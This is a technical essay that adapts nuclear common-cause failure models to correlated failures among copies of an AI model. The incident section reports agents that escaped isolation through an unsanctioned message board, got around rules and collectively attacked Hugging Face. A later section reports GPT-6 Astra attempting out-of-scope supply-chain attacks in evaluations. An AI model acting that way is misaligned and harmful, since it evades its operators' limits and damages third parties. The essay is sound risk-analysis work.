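Copies also tend to fall into overlapping groups. Six copies may have the same weights, while four share a system prompt and three, including at least one outside those four, read the same database. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) offers a way to handle these overlaps when agents vote on whether to carry out an action. The analyst lists the faults to guard against, traces which agents each fault could reach, and finds the smallest number of faults that together reach enough agents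 to approve the action. If approval takes three votes out of five and one stale data feed reaches three of the voters, that number is one. Adding voters while the threshold stays at three cannot increase the number.

The score depends on which faults the list includes. Under a two-of-three rule, three copies of one model that draw on separate evidence score two if the list leaves out faults in the model itself, and one if it includes such a fault. Three different models that all read the same corrupted record also score one, because using different models does not protect against errors in shared evidence.

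He and Yu count possible routes to failure but do not estimate their probabilities. A fault that reaches an agent may not make it fail, and a score of one may refer to a very unlikely fault. They check the method with derivations and simulations and leave tests on real models to others. An analyst can combine their approach with the parametric models by grouping copies that have the same weights, prompt, settings and role, and treating the failure of a shared database or search engine as a separate event.

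The NRC keeps most groups within a single plant system, partly because larger groups would be too complex for the existing models. An alpha-factor model of 1,000 copies would require estimating 999 fractions.

### When dependence does harm

Suppose that 1,000 copies each work on a different task and that each fails with probability 0.001 per round. These figures are invented. Under the beta-factor model, the probability that at least one copy fails is

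1 − (1 − βQ_t) × (1 − (1 − β)Q_t)^1000.

The table gives the result for three values of the beta factor, along with the failure probability of three such copies that back one another up on a single task.

| Beta factor | At least one of 1,000 copies fails | Average number of failures per round | Average number in rounds with a failure | All three backup copies fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1 | 1.6 | 1 in a billion |
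| 0.9 | 9.6% | 1 | 10 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

For the three backup copies, dependence is purely harmful because it raises the chance of losing all three from one in a billion to one in 1,000. For the 1,000 copies on separate tasks, the average stays at one failure per round, but the failures occur in larger batches and in far fewer rounds.

Whether the batches matter depends on the consequences of a failure. If every failed task costs the same to repair, the operator's average cost is the same in every row. If a single failure would be a disaster, such as the release of a secret that every copy holds, the operator is better off with a high beta factor, because disasters then happen once in 1,000 rounds instead of in most rounds. But if the operator's staff can repair up to 20 failed tasks in a round, the success criterion is 980 working copies out of 1,000.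 With independent failures, the staff would almost never face more than 20. With a beta factor of 0.9, they would face 1,000 at once in about 9 rounds out of 10,000.

The batches of 1,000 arise partly because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every copy fail. A corrupted system prompt might ruin nearly all of 1,000 different tasks, but most misconceptions would affect only the tasks that depend on them.

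### Shared elements with events of their own

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system's failure back to the combinations of basic events that can cause it. If the analyst models a shared element explicitly, it appears in the tree as one event connected to everything that depends on it.

Ma and colleagues call it an internal failure when redundant software fails together, and an external failure when a digital controller fails and disables several pumps. External failures fall outside the traditional definition of a common-cause failure because they come from a dependency built into the plant, which belongs in the logic of the fault tree. In these terms, a flaw in the copies' weights is an internal failure and an outage of their search engine is an external one.

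In another invented example, three copies of a model back one another up, and all three need the same search engine, which is down on 0.2 percent of demands. Apart from these outages, each copy fails on 1 percent of demands, either for reasons of its own or because of the shared weights, with a beta factor of 0.5. A fault tree that models the outage explicitly adds it to the shared part of the copies' failures, 0.002 + 0.005, and gives a system failure probability of about 0.007. Counting the outages as failures of the copies instead raises Q_t to 0.012 and the beta factor to 0.58, which also gives about 0.007.

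The explicit version is easier to update and extend. If adding a second search engine nearly eliminates outages, the analyst deletes one term and gets 0.005, while the folded version needs a new Q_t and a new beta factor. If a human reviewer who backs up the copies uses the same search engine, the analyst can also connect the outage to the reviewer in the tree, which a beta factor for the copies can't represent. Recovery is also simpler to represent. In the NRC's treatment of support systems, everything that depends on a failed system stays unavailable until someone restores that system, and may then become available again all at once.

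The main danger is counting the outage twice. If the analyst gives the search engine its own event but leaves its outages in the records used to estimate Q_t and the beta factor, the result is 0.009 instead of 0.007. The analyst should therefore give an element its own event only when they can name it, estimate its probability separately and remove its effects from the rest of the data. Other shared causes are better left in the beta factor.

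### Identical software in redundant channels

Nuclear plants have had to deal with identical programs in redundant safety channels since they began to replace analog controls with digital ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, describe guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, published in 2021. Under this guidance, the analyst assumes with probability 1 that a software fault has disabled the entire safety system, rather than estimating how often the channels fail together. The analyst then calculates how much this raises the risk to the plant, for instance the expected frequency of core damage. The size of the increase determines how much the designers must do to reduce the risk. They then look for scenarios in which the software could issue an unsafe command, and eliminate or mitigate each one.

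Bao and colleagues object that this deliberately pessimistic assumption can hide the safety gains from digital equipment and can lead plants to add expensive diversity where a shared failure would matter little. The objection is fair, though they are promoting a competing method. They enter software failures in the fault tree as basic events with estimated probabilities, and search for shared failures at each level of redundancy, from the units inside one channel to the whole system. They also separate defects inside the software from misleading or incorrect inputs. The same distinction applies to copies of a model, since a forged document can mislead a copy whose weights have no relevant flaw.

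The pessimistic assumption is still a good first step for copies, because it needs no beta factor. Suppose that one proposed software change in 50 is harmful, and that the company's later tests miss one harmful change in 20. If all three reviewing copies approved everything, one change in 1,000 would do harm. A company that could accept this rate would not need to know how the copies' failures are related. Otherwise, it would need to estimate how often all three copies miss the same harmful change, accurately enough to justify relying on them.

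### The weights as one component

An analyst can also enter the weights in the fault tree as a single component. Each copy then fails if the weights fail on that demand, or if something goes wrong in that copy alone, such as an unlucky draw or a misleading passage in its context. A physical argument for this is that one set of weights in memory can serve every copy. The analyst also doesn't need to list the model's misconceptions, because one event covers them all. For a single group that receives the same input, the calculation is the same as in the beta-factor model, and the probability that the weights fail is βQ_t.

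The two approaches differ when one model fills several roles. If one copy writes software and another checks it, they have different jobs and different failure probabilities, so the NRC's rule would put them in separate groups and the analysis would omit the link between them. In an invented example, the writer makes a harmful error on 1 percent of tasks, and the checker misses 10 percent of errors that testers plant. If the copies were independent, one task in 1,000 would end with an undetected error. But if half the writer's errors came from misconceptions in the weights, and the checker missed all of those because it had the same misconceptions, the rate would be 0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055, more than five times as high. A single weights event connected to both copies would capture this effect, unlike a beta factor for a group of writers or a group of checkers.

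The NRC acknowledges a similar gap in its own plant models, which leave out common-cause failures between different systems and so understate the risk. It advises analysts to consider such failures when a problem affects a type of component that several systems use.

Treating the weights like a search engine has two problems. The first is that a search engine is up or down regardless of what the copies search for, while the same weights can answer one question correctly and the next one wrongly. The probability of the weights event therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. The second is that many inputs produce a wrong answer on some draws and not on others. If 60 percent of draws on a question are wrong, it makes little sense to ask whether a wrong answer came from a failure of the weights or from chance in that copy's draw.

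Treating the copies as a single component is a good approximation when they receive identical inputs and the operator has turned the randomness down. It is also better than assuming that a writer and a checker fail independently. It becomes less accurate as more of the failures come from questions that the model gets wrong only some of the time.

### Common cause and spread between copies

Errors that pass from copy to copy are cascades, which the definition of common-cause failure excludes. Cascades are harder to recognise among copies of a model than among pumps, because a message from another copy is text like any other input. A copy may read the same false statement whether an outsider planted it in a shared document or another copy wrote it.

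A shared outside cause does not become more likely when the operator adds copies, but an error that spreads between copies does, because each new copy is another possible source. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of starting an error on a given task, and every other copy then adopts it. A group of ten fails as a whole on 1 percent of tasks, and a group of 100 on 9.5 percent. Each copy's failure probability rises by the same amount, because every copy fails whenever any of them does. The standard models cannot represent this increase, since they treat Q_t as a property of the component that does not depend on group size.

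An experimenter can separate failures with a shared cause from failures that spread between copies by running the same tasks twice, once with the copies able to exchange messages and once without. Failures that still coincide when the copies are isolated come from a shared cause or from chance. The additional failures in the connected run measure the spread. The two effects can also reinforce each other, because copies with the same weights are likely to find the same argument convincing, so a message that persuades one may persuade most of them.

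### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers are estimates because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

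An analyst could try to code this as one common-cause event, with participation in the attack as the failure. The event easily meets two of the four criteria in the nuclear definition, because hundreds of agents failed and they did so within a short period, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that it first found evidence that its agents might be responsible on 20 July, so the whole attack also falls within the time the operator took to notice.

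The definition's other two criteria are hard to apply here. They require a single shared cause and require each failure to lie inside the component's boundary, but messages from other agents crossed that boundary and helped cause the failures.

The result depends heavily on the size of the group, which is also uncertain. The 700 participants were about 58 percent of the agents that used the board, but at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90 percent quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Membership also changed, as new batches of agents arrived on 10 and 11 July and a large fraction stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish.

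If the analyst defines the group as the board's 1,200 users, the alpha-factor record includes one event of size 700. An estimate from that event alone would set α_700 to 1 and every other factor to zero, which is useless for prediction. Under the beta-factor model, the analyst would have to count the event as a failure of all 1,200 or ignore it.

The coding also loses the order of events. The main message board began with one agent on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. On 11 July one agent posted a finding, another confirmed it, and hundreds then abandoned other projects to take part in the attack. Agents also gave one another work, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably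 could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The standard models treat a failed component as lost to the system, so they cannot describe failed components that help one another do more damage.

The agents also had shared causes acting on them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, which drove them to look for ways around the rules. OpenAI says it had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that part of this training took place while an earlier unsanctioned board existed. Agents had been leaving one another notes of this kind since May. These influences could affect an agent before it read any messages on the July board. However, METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it does not compare them with agents that had the same training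 and tasks but no contact with the others.

The agents also did not all have the same weights. METR attributes about 95 percent of the attacking agents to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. A search for users of the board found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model may itself have had more than one set of weights, because OpenAI refers to a family of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The involvement of agents with different weights suggests that identical weights were not necessary for the attack to spread. However, both models came from OpenAI and may have shared much of their training.

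A more useful coding would divide the incident into parts. The fault tree would include the opening of a channel between agents as an explicit event. A common-cause model would cover how many agents turn to an attack without any contact, and a separate model of spread would cover the chance that an agent joins after reading the others' messages. The 533 agents provide a rough figure for that chance, at least for agents already used to working with the board. The best evidence for how many agents would have attacked without contact would be the transcripts of the many thousands that never used the board.

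## Modelling copies that share weights but not random draws

Copies that never communicate can still fail together, because an input that one gets wrong may be hard for all of them. The beta-factor model gives a quick first estimate of how much this reduces the value of redundancy.

### The limit on redundancy

When one working copy out of *m* is enough, the beta-factor model puts the system's failure probability at

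βQ_t + ((1 − β)Q_t)^m.

Extra copies reduce only the second term. A single copy fails with probability Q_t, so redundancy cannot cut the failure probability by more than a factor of about 1/β, however many copies the operator adds. That limit is a factor of 10 if β is 0.1, 2 if β is 0.5, and 1.01 if β is 0.99. The first few extra copies provide nearly all the gain. For example, if Q_t is 0.01 and β is 0.5, the probability that all copies fail together is 0.005025 with two copies and 0.005 with 1,000.

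At β = 1, the group fails exactly as often as one copy, so the analyst needs no data on joint failures and is uncertain only about Q_t. Suppose a model gets all 300 tasks right in a test, which lets the analyst claim with 95 percent confidence that Q_t is below about 1 percent. If three copies failed independently, the probability of losing all three would be below one in a million. At β = 1, the bound is still 1 percent. The 300 results contain no information about joint failures, so the 10,000-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

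As a default, β = 1 can't understate the risk when one working copy is enough, because the copies can't all fail together more often than the first one fails. It can understate the risk under other success criteria, such as a majority vote, which can fail more often than a single copy. An operator who assumed β = 1 would also never add a second copy, even where one would help a great deal.

### Independence on a single input

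One can test whether the beta factor is 1 by running the model many times on one fixed input. The fraction of runs that fail approaches the per-input failure probability, *p*. "Input" here means everything the copies share at the start, including the system prompt and any common documents.

If the copies make separate random draws and do not communicate, they behave on that input like coins with the same bias. One copy's failure reveals nothing about the others that *p* does not already tell. Two copies both fail with probability *p*², and *m* copies all fail with probability *p*^m. Dependence appears only when the analyst averages over inputs. Writing E for the average over the inputs the group will meet,

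Q_t = E[*p*], and the probability that two copies both fail is E[*p*²] = Q_t² + Var(*p*),

where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* across inputs. The excess over independence is exactly this variance. In an invented case, *p* is 0.02 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, so Q_t is 0.01 and two copies fail together on 2 inputs in 10,000. If *p* is instead 1 on one input in 100 and 0 on all others, Q_t is again 0.01, but two copies fail together on 100 inputs in 10,000.

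The correlation between two copies' failures is

ρ = Var(*p*) / (Q_t(1 − Q_t)).

When failures are rare, ρ is almost the same as the beta factor for a pair. ρ reaches 1 only if *p* is always 0 or 1, because at any value in between, one copy can fail while another succeeds on the same input. Fully deterministic runs on identical inputs meet this condition. If *p* is the same on every input, the copies fail independently even though they share every weight. The variance of *p* can't be negative, so copies given the same input never fail together less often than independent copies would.

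The argument depends on the draws being independent. If the software gives every copy the same random seed, they all produce the same answer, and the beta factor is 1 even when *p* is one half. The same happens if the software stores the first answer and returns it for every repeat request. An event during the run, such as a search engine failing for all the copies at once, also breaks the independence unless the analyst treats it as part of the input or models it as a separate event.

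### Eckhardt and Lee's theory of hard inputs

Software engineers developed this theory for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the system takes a vote among the programs' outputs. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why they might not, even if the teams never speak to each other.

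Their theory treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write. Each input has some probability of making a randomly drawn program fail. If that probability is higher for some inputs than for others, two programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates. This can happen even when the teams work in complete isolation, because they can still make mistakes on the same hard inputs.

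The same mathematics applies to copies of a model, with *p* in place of Eckhardt and Lee's function, but the randomness comes from a different source. A finished program normally gives the same output for the same input, so chance enters when a team writes it. A copy of a model makes a fresh random draw each time it answers, so repeated runs are enough to measure *p*, while measuring how hard an input is for human programmers would take many teams.

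When copies write programs, the original theory applies almost unchanged, because each generated program is a new version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions that differed in model, programming language or the software around the model. If the versions had failed independently, about 115 coincident failures would have been expected, but the experiment produced 429. Versions from different agents and in different languages sometimes failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found failures concentrated on the same inputs. The failures of stronger models were more distinct from those of other models, but programs from any one model still tended to fail together.

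Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that teams write by different methods. Each method then has its own per-input probability, and two versions fail together with probability

E[*p*_A *p*_B] = Q_A Q_B + Cov(*p*_A, *p*_B).

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, so diverse versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Copies with different system prompts fit this version of the theory, although their shared weights make strongly opposed weaknesses unlikely.

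### How often *p* is 0 or 1

The case for β = 1 is strongest when the copies run with the randomness turned down. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this. They had three models list the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, and submitted each page to each model ten times.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model running at the lowest randomness setting, failed all ten runs on each of three chemicals and made no errors on the other six. Its observed *p* was therefore 0 or 1 for every chemical, and extra copies would have corrected nothing. Gemini-2.5-Flash, running at the same setting, failed seven times, all on one chemical that it got right in the other two or three usable runs. Its *p* for that chemical was about 0.7 or 0.8, so a second copy would sometimes have corrected the first. The lowest randomness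 setting evidently does not guarantee identical answers. Nine hand-picked chemicals are too few to show how common either pattern is.

The same experiment illustrates the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller allowed for. On the seven chemicals with more than one hazard statement, Gemini and Qwen would have failed together in about three of the 70 runs if their failures had been independent. Any such run would also have made the majority vote fail, but the vote failed only once. The two models were weak on different chemicals, an advantage that copies of one model don't have.

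Longer tasks leave more room for chance. *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on software engineering tasks, found that the same task could succeed or fail depending on the attempt. Its measure of spread ranged from 0.027 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most consistent model, to 0.323 for DeepSeek V3.2. The benchmark also divides the variance into a part between tasks and a part within them, and this division has a direct meaning for common-cause models:

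Q_t(1 − Q_t) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)].

The left side is the total variance of one copy's success or failure. The first term on the right is the part due to differences between inputs, and the second is the part due to fresh random draws on a single input. The correlation ρ is the first term's share of the total. Beta is therefore 1 only if repeated attempts at a task always have the same outcome.

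Turning the randomness down usually pushes *p* towards 0 or 1, which raises the shared fraction but may lower the failure rate. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the wrong one on 40 percent of draws. At the lowest setting it always picks the more probable answer, so *p* falls from 0.4 to 0. If it had been wrong on 60 percent of draws, *p* would rise from 0.6 to 1. An operator who compared only the beta factors of the two settings would miss the change in the failure rate, Q_t.

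Suppose each copy has probability *p* of answering a given input wrongly, and the copies' random draws are independent. At least two of three copies will then be wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 0.216 when *p* is 0.3 and 0.648 when *p* is 0.6. A majority vote therefore helps on inputs where *p* is below one half and does harm where it is above. As the number of voters grows, the vote's overall failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which *p* exceeds one half, assuming that wrong copies agree with each other.

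### What a pooled failure rate leaves out

Most published tests report one failure rate averaged over all inputs, which estimates Q_t but gives no information about the spread of *p*. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, is a good example, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target depends on. The institute's researchers put OpenAI's models into simulated cybersecurity exercises. They generated 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off.

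Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

The rate of 29.2 percent could arise if *p* were 0.292 in every scenario, or if *p* were 1 in 29.2 percent of scenarios and 0 in the rest. The table shows what each case would mean for copies that face the same scenario.

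| Outcome | *p* is 0.292 everywhere | *p* is always 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 copies attack | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| At least 1 of 3 attacks | 64.5% | 29.2% |
| At least 1 of 10 attacks | 96.8% | 29.2% |

One attack is enough to do harm, so the lower rows matter most. In those rows, perfect dependence is the less dangerous case. If *p* were the same everywhere, ten copies would almost certainly produce at least one attack.

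Other results suggest that *p* lies between these extremes. The researchers selected the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra out of scope in early tests. If *p* were always 0 or 1, those scenarios should have led it out of scope in nearly every later run, but the model took unsanctioned actions outside the exercise in 26 of 50 runs. That count includes lesser steps such as creating a fake identity. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers made the simulation more realistic after the early tests, which may have changed *p* in some scenarios. A count of how many scenarios produced each number of attacks, from zero to five, would be more informative.

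The runs also differed in the responses of the simulated computers and people, which another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented. Two runs of one scenario could therefore develop differently for reasons other than GPT-6 Astra's random draws. Copies in a real deployment might all deal with the same website or project maintainer. They would then share circumstances that varied between the test runs, and their failures could be more closely related than the repeated runs imply. Many runs ended while GPT-6 Astra was still stuck on creating an account, so *p* for a full attack would probably rise if the copies had more time.

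### Shared instructions and separate tasks

Many groups of copies work on different inputs. If each copy's input is drawn independently from the same pool of tasks, and Q_t is known, the copies fail independently however much *p* varies. Shared weights make failures dependent only when the copies also share something else, such as part of the input.

A shared system prompt can make copies' failures correlated. Souly and colleagues repeated the ten selected scenarios with an added line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If an operator is equally likely to include or omit such a line, and gives every copy the same instructions, then all the copies have an average failure probability of either 0.52 or 0.08, even if they work on separately drawn scenarios. The resulting correlation between two copies' failures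 is 0.23, all of it due to whether their instructions include that line.

The formula for ρ is the same, with *p* replaced by the average failure probability under each set of instructions. Once the operator has chosen the wording and the analyst knows its effect, this source of dependence disappears, and the choice raises or lowers Q_t instead.

Uncertainty about Q_t also makes the analyst's forecasts for different copies dependent. If a new model might fail on 1 percent of tasks or on 10 percent, an early failure by one copy makes the higher rate more likely, which raises the predicted chance of failure for every other copy. This dependence comes from the analyst's limited knowledge and would remain even if the copies themselves failed independently. It weakens as testing narrows the range for Q_t, whereas dependence from hard inputs does not.

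### Alpha factors from the distribution of *p*

For a group that receives the same input, the distribution of *p* determines every parameter of the standard models. On an input with a given *p*, the number of failures among *m* copies follows a binomial distribution. The probability that exactly *k* copies fail is therefore

P_k = C(*m*, *k*) × E[*p*^k (1 − *p*)^(*m*−*k*)].

If the analyst treats each input on which any copy fails as one failure event, the alpha factors are

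α_k = P_k / (1 − P_0),

where P_0 is the probability that no copy fails. Putting these factors into the formula for non-staggered testing gives back

Q_k = E[*p*^k (1 − *p*)^(*m*−*k*)],

which is the probability that *k* specific copies fail and the others succeed. For *k* = *m* this is the all-fail probability, E[*p*^m].

The binomial failure rate model is the special case in which *p* takes only a few values, while a general distribution allows any degree of difficulty.

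A theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that working with *p* loses little generality. If components are interchangeable and the group could in principle grow without limit, their joint behaviour must be a mixture of independent trials with a varying probability. Pumps meet the second condition only loosely, since a plant has a fixed number of them. Copies of a model meet it better, because an operator can always start another.

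### Two groups that look the same in pairs

To calculate E[*p*^m] for a large group, the analyst needs to know the shape of the distribution of *p*, and very little of that shape can be learned from pairs of copies. The following two invented models both have a Q_t of 0.01 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

In the first, *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 that has nothing to do with the beta factor. Its two parameters are *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.99. The mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*) = 0.01, and the correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1) = 0.5. About 87 percent of inputs have a *p* below one in a million, 0.7 percent have a *p* above one half, and only about one in 10,000 has a *p* above 0.99. The all-fail probability is the product

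E[*p*^m] = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*a* + *m* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *m* − 1).

For three copies this is 0.01 × 0.505 × 0.67 = 0.0034.

The second model mixes two kinds of input. On about 0.5 percent of inputs every copy fails, and on the rest *p* is 0.005. The probability that all copies fail is 0.0050 for three copies and stays there for any larger number.

| Outcome on one input | Independent copies | Beta distribution | Mixture |
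|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 fail | 0.0001 | 0.00505 | 0.00505 |
| All 3 fail | 0.000001 | 0.0034 | 0.0050 |
| All 10 fail | almost 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |
| All 1,000 fail | almost 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0050 |
| At least 2 of 3 fail | 0.0003 | 0.0084 | 0.0051 |
| At least 1 of 1,000 fails | almost 1 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Testing copies in pairs cannot distinguish these two models, however many tests are run, but all 1,000 copies in a fleet are about 500 times more likely to fail together under the mixture than under the beta distribution. Which model is worse also depends on the success criterion. A majority vote among three copies fails more often under the beta distribution, which has more inputs of moderate difficulty. If one failure among 1,000 copies is enough to cause harm, the mixture is far worse, because even its easy inputs have a *p* of 0.005.

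In the example, the pairs suggest a beta factor of about 0.5, so the 1/β limit on the improvement from redundancy should be about two. The mixture stays within this limit, but under the beta distribution three copies improve on one by a factor of three, and 1,000 copies by a factor of more than 900. The limit follows from the beta-factor model's assumption that every shared cause defeats the whole group. However many copies are added, the group's failure probability cannot fall below the share of inputs on which *p* is exactly 1.

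Pair data do at least set bounds for larger groups. Given a mean of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all copies fail must lie between 0.0026 and 0.0050 for three copies, and between practically zero and 0.0050 for 1,000. The upper bound is the mixture in the table. The lower bound comes from a model in which about 2 percent of inputs have a *p* of 0.505 and the rest have a *p* of 0. A beta factor estimated accurately from pairs therefore gives a very nearly safe upper limit on the probability that every copy fails, whatever the group's size. This limit does not apply to a majority vote. In the lower-bound model, two or more of three copies fail on slightly over 1 percent of inputs, so a vote would be marginally worse than a single copy.

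*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a related result for groups of different models. For three or more models, the failure rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the rate at which all the models are wrong. Chen writes this rate as β, but it is not the beta factor. He calls a lump of probability on questions that every model gets wrong a "common-mode atom". The 0.5 percent of inputs in the mixture is an example. Across 67 models, he found more such questions than several methods fitted to pairs of models had predicted.

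Testing in threes would easily separate the two invented models, as their alpha factors show.

| Three copies | α_1 | α_2 | α_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 0.540 | 0.274 | 0.186 |
| Mixture | 0.743 | 0.004 | 0.253 |

Out of 10,000 inputs, exactly two copies fail on about 50 under the beta distribution and on about one under the mixture. But other distributions would match either row exactly and still give different all-fail probabilities for 1,000 copies. Tests on groups of three measure the averages of *p*, *p*² and *p*³, while the all-fail probability for 1,000 copies is the average of *p*^1000. That average depends almost entirely on inputs where *p* is very close to 1. Even when *p* is 0.999, all 1,000 copies fail only 37 percent of the time.

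### Groups too large for alpha factors

An alpha-factor model needs *m* factors for a group of *m* copies, but a fault tree that treats every possible shared failure separately needs a basic event for every set of one or more copies. That makes 2^m − 1 events, which is 7 for three copies, 1,023 for ten and over a billion for 30.

Lagos and Ávila (2026) report in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that just storing whether a system works in each combination of working and failed components takes 128 megabytes for 30 components and 128 gigabytes for 40. This is necessary when it matters which components have failed, as in a network where losing one link is worse than losing another. If only the number of failures matters, the calculation is far smaller. This is usually the case for identical copies given the same input, and the binomial formula then gives the probability of each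 number of failures directly.

The generic alpha factors in NUREG/CR-5485 cover groups of up to eight components, and the NRC lacks operating data on large groups. With 1,000 copies, most alpha factors would have no recorded events to estimate them from, and more computing power would not supply the missing data.

Nuclear analysts have rules for converting records from one group size to another. Converting to a smaller group is straightforward. If the components are interchangeable, the analyst calculates how often a random selection of three from a group of ten would include none, one, two or three of the failed ones. Converting to a larger group requires a guess about components that were not there. Under NUREG/CR-5485, the analyst classifies each recorded event. If the analyst judges it to be a lethal shock, they assume it would disable every component of the larger group. For an ordinary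 shock, they assume each added component fails independently with the same fixed probability, as in the binomial failure rate model.

For copies, both assumptions can be badly wrong. Under the beta distribution from the example, an analyst with data on groups of three would find that when two copies have failed, the third also fails with probability 0.67. If the analyst treats the joint failures as ordinary shocks and applies 0.67 to every further copy, the estimated probability that all ten copies fail is about 0.0002. The true value is 0.0010, five times as high. The fixed probability is too low because each failure is further evidence that the input is hard. After three failures the chance that a fourth copy fails is 0.75, and after nine failures the chance that a tenth fails is 0.90. Treating every double failure as a lethal shock gives 0.005, which is too high, although in the mixture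 the same treatment is almost exactly right.

Reliability engineers have more shock models to choose from than the two in the nuclear guide. Lagos and Ávila use a family called Lévy-frailty Marshall-Olkin models, which includes the binomial failure rate and lethal-shock models. One random process acts on all the components, and given the path of that process, each component fails independently. The process has much the same role as input difficulty does for copies, but it acts over time. In their experiments on repair policies, they matched 31 failure models to one pairwise beta factor and applied them to 22 networks. An analyst of copies can likewise choose several distributions of *p* that fit the pair data and calculate the fleet's failure probability under each. For 1,000 copies in the example above, the probabilities would range from practically zero to 0.005.

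## Estimating the parameters without an operating record

Several distributions of the per-input failure probability *p* can fit the same results from pairs of copies, so an analyst needs data both to choose a model and to set its parameters. Analysts of AI copies lack the operating history that nuclear analysts rely on, but they can use much of the nuclear procedure for turning untidy events into counts.

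### From event reports to alpha factors

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the US database of common-cause failures for the NRC. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how events enter it. Analysts read the failure reports from plants, pick out those that may have a common cause and code each one in a standard form. Two data analysts review every event, a risk analyst checks the results for consistency, and experts from outside the laboratory do a final review. The database also holds counts of independent failures, which supply most of n_1 in the alpha-factor formula.

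Reports often leave it unclear how many components failed, for example when one was degraded but still running. Analysts express this uncertainty as an impact vector, which lists the probability of each possible number of failures. In a hypothetical group of three pumps, A seized, B kept running on a worn bearing, and C was sound. If the analyst gives B an even chance of failing on a real demand, the impact vector puts 0.5 on one failure and 0.5 on two, so the event adds 0.5 to both n_1 and n_2.

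The analyst also judges the probability that the failures happened close enough together in time and the probability that they had the same cause. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the analyst assigns a probability of 0.4 to a common-cause event and 0.6 to the two pumps having failed independently.

The record covers a whole industry, but an analyst usually wants figures for one plant. An applicability factor between 0 and 1 reduces an event's contribution if its cause or coupling factor is less likely at that plant. Ice in a water intake, for example, might get a factor near zero for a plant in a hot climate. But discounting only the joint events distorts the ratio of joint to single failures. In a hypothetical record of 95 single failures and 5 joint ones, halving the joint events lowers their share from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, even if half of the single failures were also irrelevant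 to the plant and the share should have stayed at 5 percent.

Finally, the analyst combines the counts with a prior distribution, which expresses what they believed about the alpha factors beforehand. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, write the standard update as

estimate of α_k = (n_k + *s* t_k) / (N + *s*),

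where t_k is the value the analyst expected, N is the number of recorded failure events, and *s* is the number of events that the prior is worth. If *s* is 10, the prior has as much influence as ten observed events.

Analysts use judgement at every stage of this procedure. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder say that analysts can still interpret the same report differently, despite all the reviews. For years, the priors were even harder to inspect. NUREG/CR-5485 presented a set in 1998 without documenting in detail how its analysts had calculated them, and the fullest account that Ma, Atwood and Schroeder could cite was a white paper from 2010.

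### A shrinking record

New data from nuclear plants are also becoming scarce. Ma and colleagues (2026) give the number of common-cause events at US plants in successive periods. A complete event is one in which the whole group fails.

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
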